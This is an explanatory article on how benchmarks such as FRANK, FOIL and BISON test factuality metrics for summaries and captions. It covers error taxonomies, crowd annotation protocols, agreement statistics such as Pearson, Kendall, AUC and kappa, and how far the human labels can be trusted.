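# Benchmarks that test factuality metrics: how FRANK, FOIL and BISON are built and what agreement with human labels can show

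## What does it mean to test a factuality metric?

A factuality metric is a program that scores how well a source supports a text, such as how well a news article supports its summary or a photograph supports its caption. Systems that write summaries and captions produce fluent sentences even when they get the facts wrong, and checking their output by hand is slow, so researchers leave much of the checking to metrics. Metrics also make mistakes. Testing a metric, rather than the systems it scores, is called meta-evaluation.

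*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) gives a one-sentence news passage as an example, slightly reworded here: "The FDA approved the first vaccine for Ebola in 2019, five years after the initial outbreak in 2014." The FDA is the US drug regulator. One system might summarize this as "The FDA approved the first vaccine for Ebola in 2019" and another as "The FDA approved the first vaccine for Ebola in 2014". Real systems do make mistakes like the wrong date in the second summary. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) includes a machine-written claim that dates the video game Space Invaders to 1970, where the article had the late 1970s.

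A good metric scores the 2019 summary above the 2014 summary. But a metric that picked at random would do so half the time, so one pair is weak evidence. A real test needs many texts whose correctness was established independently of the metric, and a statistic that measures how closely the metric's scores agree with those labels. The main difficulties are deciding what counts as a correct text, where to get the labels and which statistic to use.

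### Support by the source and truth in the world

A text is factually consistent if its source supports it, whether or not it is true in the world. The summarization literature usually uses "factuality" in this narrower sense. Pagnoni and colleagues treat the article as the "world" of a summary. Kryściński and colleagues also distinguish consistency checking from fact-checking, which tests a claim against all available knowledge.

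A statement can be consistent with its source without being true, and the reverse. A summary that dated the first Ebola outbreak to 2014 would be consistent with the passage above but false, since scientists identified the disease in 1976. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model has to answer from that document and replies "Paris", its answer is true but contradicts the source.

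A hallucination is content in a generated text that its source does not support. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misuse material from the document (such as giving 2014 instead of 2019), and extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. Extrinsic hallucinations can be true. For example, one article in the study covers the choice of a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election, and both a machine-written summary and a journalist's summary correctly added "2016". In summaries of 500 BBC articles, annotators found more than 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations to be wrong. But the models pretrained on large amounts of text had the highest share of true ones, so checking a summary against its source and checking it against the facts should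 give different results more often as models are trained to store more knowledge.

Researchers disagree about whether to accept true additions. Maynez and colleagues accept them when they improve the summary. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of consistency metrics by Honovich and colleagues, rejects them because judgments about the real world depend on what the judge knows and believes. The strict rule makes the test better defined, which is a good reason to prefer it here, but it will lower the scores of some summaries that readers would find helpful.

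The labels and the metric have to follow the same rule, whichever one the tester picks. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a mismatch on 900 machine-written answers to general-knowledge questions. Under a faithfulness rule, an answer is hallucinated if at least one of its claims does not follow from the reference answer. Under a correctness rule, it is hallucinated if at least one of its claims contradicts the reference or is both specific and false. Human annotators applied the correctness rule. Most of the errors made by automatic labelers that approximated the faithfulness rule were false alarms, because these labelers counted true details as hallucinations when the short reference answer left them out.

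Papers also define hallucination differently. Bang and colleagues include conflict with a model's training data, which a metric that compares a summary only with its article could not detect. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) says that anyone who alleges a hallucination should first name the source of truth, which for summarization is the source document.

### How metrics arrive at a score

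The oldest metrics, such as ROUGE, count the words or short word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. If the reference is the sentence about 2019, the 2014 summary shares nine of its ten words and scores 0.90 on single words. A correct paraphrase, "US regulators cleared an Ebola vaccine for the first time in 2019", scores only 0.64. If the passage itself is the reference, the 2014 and 2019 summaries get the same score, because "in 2014" also occurs in the passage. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) attributes the weakness to the equal weight that such counts give every word, so adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but barely changes the score.

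Embedding metrics replace exact matches with degrees of similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a sentence or an image, and similar things have similar numbers. BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) computes an embedding for each word in its context. Its precision version matches each word of the summary to the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. CLIPScore (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) compares a caption directly with an image and needs no reference caption. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and computes 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0), where c and v are the embeddings of the caption and the image and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hallucination to Truth* that overlap and similarity scores do not measure factual correctness, and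 that a false text can score high on them. These scores may still correlate with factual correctness well enough to be useful, but only a test can show whether they do.

Entailment classifiers test more directly whether the source implies the text. FactCC, by Kryściński and colleagues, takes an article and one summary sentence and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent. It was trained on news sentences that a program had altered by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by inserting a negation. DAE tests smaller units, the grammatical links between words, such as the one between "approved" and "2014".

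QAGS, the metric of Wang and colleagues, compares answers to questions about the summary. One model generates the questions, and another answers each one twice, once from the article and once from the summary. The score is the average overlap between the two answers. For example, if the question is when the FDA approved the vaccine, the second model should answer 2019 from the passage and 2014 from the faulty summary. FEQA follows the same scheme.

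The most recent metrics are LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to rate a text. They are flexible, but their ratings depend a good deal on the prompt. When Valjakka and colleagues changed the criterion in the prompt from faithfulness to factual correctness, agreement with the human labels rose for most combinations of judge and answering model. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, also raise the concern that evaluation may be circular when the judge and the system under test share biases.

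### Where the right answers come from

One way to establish the right answers is to take texts that real systems wrote, ask several people whether the source supports each one, and combine their judgments into a human label. FRANK, the benchmark by Pagnoni and colleagues, does this for 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles. This method captures errors that systems actually make, but it depends on annotators, who are expensive and disagree with one another. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowdsourcing a larger set of labels, found the workers' agreement too low, and labeled the sentences themselves.

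The alternative is to use test items whose correct answer is known in advance. A tester starts with a correct item and makes or finds a wrong one to pair with it, called a distractor. The two Ebola summaries form such a pair, so no annotator has to judge which is right. FOIL, introduced in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2017), takes captions that people wrote for photographs and replaces one noun, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle", to make a false caption called a foil. BISON, introduced in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)* (Hu, Misra and van der Maaten, 2019), keeps the caption and changes the image. The metric has to choose which of two similar photographs the caption fits, so BISON contains no false text.

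FOIL uses human raters in a different role, to show how hard its task is for people. Shekhar and colleagues had three raters classify each of 984 captions as correct or wrong, and the majority was right about 93 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure the quality of any machine-written caption.

Planting errors to make test items lets a benchmark's designers know the correct answer for certain and control the error. Once the method exists, adding items takes little work. But planted errors may not resemble the errors real systems make. Planting them may also leave traces in the text that let a metric identify the wrong item without comparing it with the source.

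Some tests fall in between. Wang and colleagues ran QAGS on 373 source sentences, each paired with two sentences from a summarization model, one consistent with the source and one inconsistent. QAGS scored the consistent sentence higher in 72.1 percent of cases.

### Measures of agreement

That 72.1 percent is a paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the right item scores higher. Guessing yields 50 percent.

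When the labels are graded, testers use correlation coefficients, which run from −1 (perfect opposition) through 0 to 1 (perfect agreement). For example, annotators might find 0, 1, 2 and 3 consistent sentences in four three-sentence summaries. A metric that scores those summaries 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 ranks the middle two in the wrong order.

Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With x for the human scores, y for the metric's scores and a bar for an average:

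r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here r is 0.83. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so the size of the gaps between scores no longer matters. Without ties it reduces to the following, where d is the difference between a text's two ranks and n is the number of texts:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

This gives 0.80. Kendall's τ looks at every possible pair of texts:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

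Five of the six pairs agree and one does not, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The same scores have produced three different values, so a τ from one paper can't be compared with an r from another. The correlation also depends on the texts. QAGS reached a Pearson correlation of 0.545 with human judgments on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, against 0.177 for a version of ROUGE. Summaries of BBC articles paraphrase more freely, and on those QAGS reached only 0.175.

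AUC, short for "area under the curve", applies where the label is a plain yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly drawn consistent text scores above a randomly drawn inconsistent one:

AUC = consistent–inconsistent pairs in the right order / all such pairs

Ties count as half. The curve in the name plots the share of inconsistent texts that a metric catches against the share of consistent texts that it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. *TRUE* reports AUC partly because it doesn't require choosing a cut-off. *TRUE* also counts a summary as consistent only if every sentence in it is consistent. Only the last of the four summaries above meets that rule, and the metric scores it higher than the other three, so the AUC is a perfect 1. The misordering that lowered the metric's τ by a third doesn't affect the AUC, because the other three summaries now all have the same label.

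AUC is stricter than paired accuracy in one respect, because it compares texts across sources. For example, a metric might give the right and wrong summaries of one article 0.9 and 0.8, and those of another article 0.3 and 0.2. Its paired accuracy is 100 percent, but its AUC is 0.75 because the right summary that scored 0.3 ranks below the wrong one that scored 0.8. AUC is therefore the more relevant measure for filtering summaries of different articles with a single cut-off.

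Kappa measures agreement between two sets of yes-or-no labels, usually those of two annotators:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each call 90 percent of sentences consistent, they can be expected to agree on 82 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 91 percent, κ is only 0.5, because it corrects for chance agreement. Fleiss' κ covers three or more annotators. κ can also be used to measure agreement between an automatic labeler and a human. Valjakka and colleagues found a κ of 0.81 between their two annotators, and substantially lower agreement between the automatic methods and a human.

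### What depends on the metrics

Researchers use factuality metrics to decide which systems to report as more factual. *Noisy Self-Knowledge Distillation for Text Summarization* (2020), for example, describes the summarizers it trained as significantly more factually correct than their predecessors, based on the percentage of positive labels from FactCC. A significance test on those labels can show that FactCC rated the systems differently, but not that its ratings were correct. On 503 examples that Kryściński and colleagues had labeled by hand, FactCC's accuracy was 74 percent, with both classes weighted equally so that guessing would give 50 percent.

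Researchers also use automatic scores to label the answers in other tests. Valjakka and colleagues list studies of hallucination detectors that labelled an answer correct if its ROUGE score reached a cut-off. The cut-off was 0.3 in one study and 0.5 in others, so the same answer could count as correct in one study and as a hallucination in another.

A metric's errors matter more when the metric is used in training. *TRUE* lists filtering training data as one use. In *Evaluating and Improving Factuality in Multimodal Abstractive Summarization*, Wan and Bansal (2022) use a metric as a reward, which trains a summarizer to produce outputs that the metric scores highly. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) combines several metrics into its training signal. Such training does not discourage errors that the metrics miss.

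Wan and Bansal also used FRANK, FOIL and BISON to test one metric, CLIPBERTScore, a weighted sum of CLIPScore and BERTScore for summaries of illustrated articles. On FRANK, they correlated BERTScore, the text half of the metric, with human labels. On FOIL and BISON, they counted how often the metric or one of its halves gave the higher score to the right caption or the right image. They refer to "correlations" on all three in their introduction, but strictly, the word fits only FRANK, the only one of the three with human ratings of machine-written text.

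## How were the human labels in FRANK made?

Pagnoni and colleagues built FRANK from summaries that existing systems had produced for 250 articles from each of two standard news datasets, CNN/DM and XSum. CNN/DM pairs CNN and Daily Mail articles with bullet-point summaries, and the systems' summaries of these articles average three sentences. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Five systems had summarized the CNN/DM articles and four had summarized the XSum articles, which gave 2,250 summaries (1,250 + 1,000) with 4,942 sentences in total.

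Three crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each summary sentence. They saw the article and the whole summary with the sentence highlighted, because some errors can only be seen by reading several sentences together. Each worker first decided whether the sentence was factual, which here meant consistent with the article. If it wasn't, the worker chose an error type from a list, or more than one if the sentence contained several errors.

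### The seven error types

The list of error types draws on two linguistic theories. In frame semantics, a statement describes an event or state through a predicate (roughly the verb), its main participants and the circumstances. A summary can get any of these wrong. Discourse analysis deals with the links between statements. Two other types cover statements that nobody can check against the article.

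The examples below, most slightly reworded, refer to a longer version of the Ebola passage. It adds that scientists sequenced the virus's DNA, then identified possible vaccines and finally ran successful trials. It also adds that scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely that year, although trials have begun.

| Group | Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Relation | The predicate | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
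| Frame | Entity | A main participant | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Frame | Circumstance | Time, place, manner and the like | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Discourse | Coreference | A pronoun or similar expression refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | The first Ebola vaccine won approval in 2019. They say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year. |
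| Discourse | Link | The order of events or the causal connection | Scientists ran successful human trials and then sequenced the virus's DNA. |
| Verifiability | Out of article | The article does not contain the information | China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Verifiability | Grammar | The sentence makes no sense | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

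Workers could also choose "other", which made up about 1 percent of the errors. Out-of-article errors are the extrinsic hallucinations described in the previous section. They count as errors even when the added information is true. Grammar errors count only if they leave the meaning unclear.

### Why the workers judged single sentences

In a pilot study, Pagnoni and colleagues asked workers to rate whole summaries on a graded scale. They dropped this design because the ratings did not show where the errors were and the workers agreed less with one another.

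Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, found similar problems with ratings. They used four systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles and 100 XSum articles, and three workers rated each summary from 1 to 5. Agreement was 0.04 on CNN/DM and 0.22 on XSum, measured by Krippendorff's α, which works like κ but can also handle graded ratings. Many of the CNN/DM summaries received a 4 or a 5, so there was little real variation to agree on. When 43 of the workers repeated their work a week later, their own ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points.

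Tang and colleagues also had workers pick the most and the least consistent of the four summaries. This raised α, but only to 0.16 on CNN/DM and 0.25 on XSum, which are still low. It made a larger difference to the scores of whole systems on CNN/DM, where results from two halves of the annotators correlated at 0.88, compared with 0.46 for ratings. But rankings would not have given FRANK the labels it needed, because the best of four summaries may still contain an error.

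### How the workers were screened and checked

New workers began with a tutorial that used an article and several hand-written summaries that together contained every error type. They received feedback whenever they picked the wrong type. They then had to score at least 85 percent on a qualification test.

The checks continued during the task because workers can pass a test and then become careless. For each article, workers had to say which of three named entities did not appear in it. Pagnoni and colleagues also planted an erroneous sentence at the end of some summaries. It either came from a different article or had a negated statement, a swapped pronoun or scrambled words. They blocked anyone who failed the entity question or caught fewer than half of the planted errors.

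The researchers paid workers 50 percent above the average American minimum wage, with bonuses for scoring at least 60 percent on the continuing checks and for finishing sets of ten annotations. They had to block 30 percent of the workers when they offered no bonuses, and fewer than 10 percent when they did.

The planted sentences covered only four of the seven error types and included no wrong entities, the most common error in the data. The checks therefore caught workers who were not reading, but they were a weaker test of how well the remaining workers spotted a wrong name in an otherwise correct sentence.

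### How well the workers agreed

Annotators' judgments of whether a sentence was factual had a Fleiss' κ of 0.58 across all 4,942 sentences. Pagnoni and colleagues also report that 91 percent of annotators agreed with the majority. This makes agreement look higher than it is, because at least two of three yes-or-no votes always match. Three people tossing coins would reach 75 percent on average. At 91 percent, about 73 percent of the sentences got a unanimous vote.

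The workers agreed less on the type of error. On sentences that all three considered wrong, κ was 0.39 over eight categories (the seven types and "other"). The categories are therefore more useful for comparing large groups of summaries than for identifying the error in a single sentence.

The researchers also compared the majority vote with one expert's judgments on 201 datapoints and found a κ of 0.86. The expert probably labeled all the summaries of 20 articles, which would contain about 200 sentences. The paper says 20 summaries, but those would contain only about 40.

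A κ of 0.86 is high. Pagnoni and colleagues compare it with earlier work in which crowd workers' agreement with experts was 0.65 with three workers, the same number as in FRANK, and at most 0.74 with more than nine. They attribute the improvement to the error types, which they say make the yes-or-no decision more objective. That may be right, but FRANK also trained and screened its workers and used different summaries, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the error types. It also depends on a single expert.

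The disagreements followed a pattern. Pagnoni and colleagues examined cases where two workers chose the same error type and the third chose something else. When the majority chose a coreference error, the third worker saw no error 69.7 percent of the time. Typically, the error was a pronoun with the right gender and number but no one in the summary to refer to. A worker who has just read the article knows who "they" are and doesn't notice that someone reading only the summary would not. Workers also made this mistake in the tutorials, even though the instructions explicitly described it. The planted pronoun swaps would not have caught workers who missed these errors, because a swapped pronoun is visibly wrong.

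The 69.7 percent is a share of the dissenting votes, so it doesn't mean that workers missed 69.7 percent of coreference errors. The analysis covers only errors that two workers noticed. If two of the three overlooked an error, the majority label became "no error" and the analysis left it out. FRANK therefore probably contains more coreference errors than its labels show.

Workers also confused relation errors, and to a lesser degree circumstance errors, with out-of-article errors. They disagreed about whether the article gave enough information to contradict the statement or did not cover it. This affects the error category but not the yes-or-no label.

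### From nine votes to one score

A three-sentence summary has nine yes-or-no votes. Suppose they are as follows:

| Sentence | Votes on "Is it factual?" | Majority label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes, yes | consistent | 1 |
| 2 | yes, no, no | inconsistent | 0 |
| 3 | yes, yes, no | consistent | 1 |

The summary's score is the average of the sentence values:

score = (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67

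The majority vote discards some information. Sentence 3 counts as much as sentence 1, although one worker thought it was wrong.

*TRUE* requires every sentence to be consistent, so under its rule the same nine votes make the summary inconsistent. A summary with three wrong sentences gets the same label, while FRANK's average would give the first summary 0.67 and the second 0. The average suits testing whether a metric tracks how much of a summary is wrong. The strict rule is better for deciding whether to show a summary to a reader, because one wrong sentence may mislead them.

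The strict rule also penalizes longer summaries. If each sentence has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a one-sentence summary fails 10 percent of the time and a three-sentence summary 27 percent of the time. Under the averaging rule, both have an expected score of 0.9. The two rules give the same result on XSum, where each summary is a single sentence.

### How often the systems made errors

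Pagnoni and colleagues used the strict rule to count faulty summaries and found an error in 43 percent of the CNN/DM summaries and 92 percent of the XSum summaries. The gap is wider per sentence. If errors occur independently, a 43 percent error rate for three-sentence summaries means that only about 17 percent of their sentences contain an error.

The per-system rates below come from the paper's appendix. Only BERTSum, BART and BertS2S had been pretrained on large amounts of text.

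| Dataset | System | Summaries with an error | Most common error types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | Seq2Seq | 74.8% | entity, grammar |
| CNN/DM | Bottom-Up | 62.6% | entity, grammar |
| CNN/DM | BERTSum | 27.2% | entity, coreference |
| CNN/DM | Pointer-Generator | 26.5% | entity, coreference |
| CNN/DM | BART | 23.8% | coreference, entity |
| XSum | Pointer-Generator | 96.9% | out of article, entity |
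| XSum | TranS2S | 96.9% | out of article, entity |
| XSum | TConvS2S | 89.8% | out of article, entity |
| XSum | BertS2S | 83.7% | out of article, entity |

The main text of the paper swaps the BERTSum and BART figures, giving 23 percent for BERTSum and 27 percent for BART, but the difference is too small to matter much. The rates also seem to cover only about half of the data. With 250 summaries per system, every rate would be a multiple of 0.4 percent, and 26.5 and 62.6 are not. All nine rates, and the paper's overall rate of 60 percent, fit samples of 147 CNN/DM articles and 98 XSum articles. If those were the samples, BART beat BERTSum by five summaries. Weighted by the full number of summaries, the nine rates would give an overall figure of about 65 percent. This is close to the figure in *TRUE*, which uses 671 FRANK summaries and labels 66.8 percent of them inconsistent.

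Pointer-Generator is the only system that appears in both halves of the table. It can copy words from its input, and on CNN/DM it often copies whole sentences, which rarely introduces errors. Copying does not work on XSum, where each reference summary is the article's introductory sentence and often contains facts that the rest of the article lacks. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9 percent of these reference summaries, which BBC journalists wrote, and a system trained on them learns to add facts that are not in the article.

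BART's most common error type was coreference, which workers overlook most easily. Bottom-Up's errors were mostly wrong entities, so the human labels may underestimate BART's error rate by more than Bottom-Up's.

### Other ways to collect labels

FRANK's protocol is one of several, and the choice affects both what the labels can be used for and how many errors they show.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings from 1 to 5 for 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Krippendorff's α was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts. The experts then re-examined scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, and their α rose to 0.71. Since they could see one another's scores in this round, part of the increase may be conformity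 rather than better judgment.

The experts' and the crowd's average scores were almost uncorrelated. One summary, about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, was accurate but repeated itself. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd gave it 3.2 and 2.8. The crowd seems to have formed one overall impression and used it for all four questions. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of multilingual summarization, reports near-zero agreement when its own annotators used the same four criteria, and it kept only coherence and consistency.

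SummEval covers qualities that FRANK doesn't, and its graded scale can in principle express how serious an error is. But most systems averaged above 4.6 for consistency, which leaves little variation for a metric to predict. BART averaged 4.94, although FRANK's workers found an error in about a quarter of its summaries. The two benchmarks sampled different articles but used outputs from the same collection. FRANK's sentence-by-sentence procedure either catches errors that whole-summary ratings miss or produces false alarms, and these figures alone can't show which.

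Maynez and colleagues collected more detailed labels than those in FRANK. Their three trained annotators read 2,500 XSum summaries, including the journalists' own, marked the exact words that the article did not support, and labeled each marked passage as intrinsic or extrinsic. Fleiss' κ, computed word by word, was between 0.67 and 0.73. Marked words, unlike sentence labels, can be used to test whether a metric finds the error itself. Marking words takes more work per summary, and the researchers chose XSum partly because single sentences are easier to annotate. Some errors also have no clear boundaries. If a summary reverses the order of two events, an annotator could mark either event or the word that connects them.

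The rule for turning word-level labels into a summary label greatly affects how many summaries count as free of hallucination. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if all three annotators had marked the same word, which left 23 percent of the 2,500 summaries free of hallucination. *TRUE* took a majority vote on whether each summary contained any hallucination, which left only 10 percent of the same summaries consistent.

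The protocol closest to FRANK's is the one Wang and colleagues used to test QAGS. Three workers gave a yes or no for each sentence in 235 CNN/DM summaries and 239 XSum summaries, and the score was again the average of the majority votes. Workers needed less training because they had no error types to learn, but they had to write a short explanation for each answer. They failed a check if they finished in under 30 seconds or misjudged both control sentences. Krippendorff's α was 0.51 on CNN/DM and 0.34 on XSum. Without error types, these labels can show that a metric fails but give little help in identifying which kind of error it fails on.

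Wang and colleagues also changed the XSum source. Workers struggled to tell when a summary was wrong because the article often lacked basic facts such as first names, so the researchers put the journalist's summary back at the top. This made the task fairer to systems that had correctly supplied a name. But workers were then judging whether the article and the journalist's summary together supported a generated sentence, so a metric given only the article may be penalized for lacking information the workers had. Under the strict rule in *TRUE*, 48.5 percent of these XSum summaries are consistent, compared with 10 percent of those from Maynez and colleagues. Restoring the journalist's summary accounts for only part of the difference, because Wang and colleagues also tested BART, a stronger system than those in the earlier study.

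A more recent protocol varies the number of votes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers that three language models gave to questions about supplied documents. The documents average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000, so checking is slow. Annotators labeled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Supplementary sentences make no claim relevant to the question. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77 percent of the time. If such annotators erred independently on a yes-or-no question, a majority of three would be right about 87 percent of the time, so extra votes are worth paying for.

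In the first round, two annotators labeled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if fewer than three of the four labels matched, another two voted. For the remaining two thirds of the data, Chen and colleagues first removed the weakest annotators, whom they identified with the Dawid–Skene model. This model estimates each person's error rate from the pattern of agreement, without planted sentences with known answers. They then collected three votes per sentence. Fleiss' κ was 0.46 for sentences with three independent votes.

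The escalating scheme saves money by collecting extra labels only for disputed sentences. But if two annotators make the same mistake, voting ends with the wrong label. Errors such as missing antecedents, which FRANK's workers tended to overlook, could go unmarked this way. Filtering annotators by agreement has a related risk, since a careful annotator who keeps noticing errors the others miss can look unreliable.

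Chen and colleagues gave each whole answer the strictest label that any of its sentences received. In their example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gives the right dates and correctly calls the battle a turning point, but its second sentence adds a casualty figure that is not in the document. The whole answer therefore counts as unfaithful, whereas it would score 0.67 under FRANK's averaging.

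## How far can the human labels be trusted?

Screening annotators and combining their votes remove many careless mistakes, but they don't guarantee that the labels follow the benchmark's definition. Under the strict rule in *TRUE*, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary inconsistent, but an annotator may still label the summary consistent if most of it is accurate.

### Do annotators apply the strict rule?

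*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) looked for this leniency in four benchmarks that give each text a single label. AggreFact-CNN pools news summaries from FRANK, SummEval and two other datasets. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions. DiverSumm has longer summaries of reports, papers and meetings, and HaluEval has news summaries.

Five LLM judges (three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B) rated every sentence as supported (1) or unsupported (0). The researchers then combined each text's ratings by taking either the minimum, which applies the strict rule, or the mean, which gives partial credit, as FRANK's summary scores do. If the labels follow the strict rule and the judges are accurate enough, the labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

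| Benchmark | Texts | Judges whose mean fit the labels better | Pearson correlation for the largest judge (minimum / mean) | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 0.39 / 0.41 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 0.39 / 0.47 | 24 of 27 (89%) |

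The mean fit better for all five judges on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the others. Zhang, Feng and Zhou call this pattern averaging bias. A small gap doesn't rule it out, because in their simulation of AggreFact-CNN the mean led by only 0.03 when 60 percent of the labels came from an averaging rule.

Judge errors could produce the same pattern. One false alarm in a correct three-sentence summary lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only to 0.67. To see how much error the test can tolerate, suppose that each of M sentences is consistent with probability p, independently of the others, and that the judge is perfect. Strict labels then correlate at exactly 1 with the minimum. Their correlation with the mean is:

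r = √(M × p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1)))

With three sentences and p = 0.9, this is 0.95, so the minimum's lead is small and judge errors can erase it. The researchers calculated that the lead would disappear at an error rate of 17.5 percent on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2 percent on AggreFact-Other. On the other two benchmarks, the minimum would keep its lead at any error rate below 50 percent.

They estimated the judges' actual error rates by labeling the sentences of 100 texts by hand. The estimates were 12 to 16 percent on AggreFact-CNN and 14 to 29 percent on AggreFact-Other, all below the limits. The paper says the confidence intervals are also below the limits, but in its appendix they extend past the limit for every judge on AggreFact-CNN and for three of the five on AggreFact-Other, so judge error could still be the explanation on both datasets.

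The two benchmarks with unanimous results also have weaknesses. HaluEval's creators counted the published reference summaries as consistent and had ChatGPT write inconsistent ones. Because the labels don't come from raters, the result can't show how annotators judge. On AggreFact-Other, the automatic sentence splitter often produced fragments, and the researchers had to discard 54 percent of the sentences in their hand-labeled sample. Only 4 percent of the texts in that sample mixed supported and unsupported sentences, and the minimum and the mean differ only on such texts.

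The last column of the table is more direct evidence. The researchers re-labeled sentences that all five judges had flagged in texts labeled consistent, and confirmed between 50 and 89 percent of them as errors. In one case, the article said that Barcelona's manager was six games away from winning the title, but the summary said the team was six points clear.

These samples contain only 78 sentences in total. Some of the confirmed errors are leftover website text, such as an invitation to click for more football news, which hardly counts as a false claim. The researchers reviewed the sentences themselves. They could not see the judges' verdicts but could infer them, because they reviewed only sentences that all five judges had flagged. The suspicious texts made up 40 percent of the texts labeled consistent on AggreFact-Other but only 2 percent on AggreFact-CNN, the benchmark that includes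 FRANK.

People can also miss errors when they label single sentences, which matters more for FRANK because its workers judged sentences. Zhang, Feng and Zhou split about 10,000 human-labeled sentences from two other datasets into roughly five small claims each. For every judge, the mean claim score again fit the labels better than the minimum. The researchers also checked 20 sentences that had a positive label but contained a claim flagged by all five judges, and they confirmed an error in nine. One sentence reported unanimous support for a resolution, but the source said only that "the ayes have it".

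The correlations can't show whether annotators tolerate small errors or overlook them. Suppose an annotator applies the strict rule but misses each error 30 percent of the time. A summary with one error then passes 30 percent of the time, and a summary with three errors passes less than 3 percent of the time. These labels would partly track the number of errors, as the mean does, even though the annotator did no averaging. Overlooked errors are the more likely explanation for FRANK, since its workers never gave an overall verdict on a summary. Clearer instructions can discourage annotators from tolerating errors but won't help them notice errors.

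### Does a model's verdict sway the people who correct labels?

Language models can point out errors that annotators missed. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) had people review errors that an LLM proposed in summaries from an older dataset, DeFacto. The reviewers found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that DeFacto had labeled consistent. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) took examples where a model disagreed with the human label, had people re-annotate a filtered set, and found 117 mislabeled examples.

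*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) measured how such corrections change the models' own scores. It used the 235 CNN/DM summaries from the QAGS study and the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, with the yes-or-no labels from *TRUE*. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave a reason for its verdict and copied out the first unsupported passage, or wrote "none".

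When the two models and the label did not all agree, two of the researchers decided the case. They saw the original label and both models' reasons and passages, but not each other's decisions. They reviewed all 41 conflicts in QAGS and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. They agreed with each other on 88 percent of the QAGS cases and 83 percent of the SummEval cases, and discussed the rest.

| | QAGS | SummEval |
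|---|---|---|
| Adjudicators sided with the models when both contradicted the label | 15 of 21 (71%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |
| GPT-5 Mini's accuracy, before and after | 86.0% → 90.2% | 88.7% → 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy, before and after | 87.7% → 96.2% | 86.9% → 90.7% |

The later SummEval accuracies are estimates, which assume that the 142 unreviewed conflicts would have gone the same way.

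The adjudicators were much more likely to find an error when a model had named one. The paper's breakdown of the outcomes implies that when at least one model had pointed to an unsupported passage, they called the summary inconsistent in 94 of 101 cases. When the only sign of an error was the original label, which gave no reason or passage, they upheld the label in 13 of 40 cases. The models may have been right, but people may also find it easier to accept an error when someone shows them where it is and explains it. This study can't separate the two explanations.

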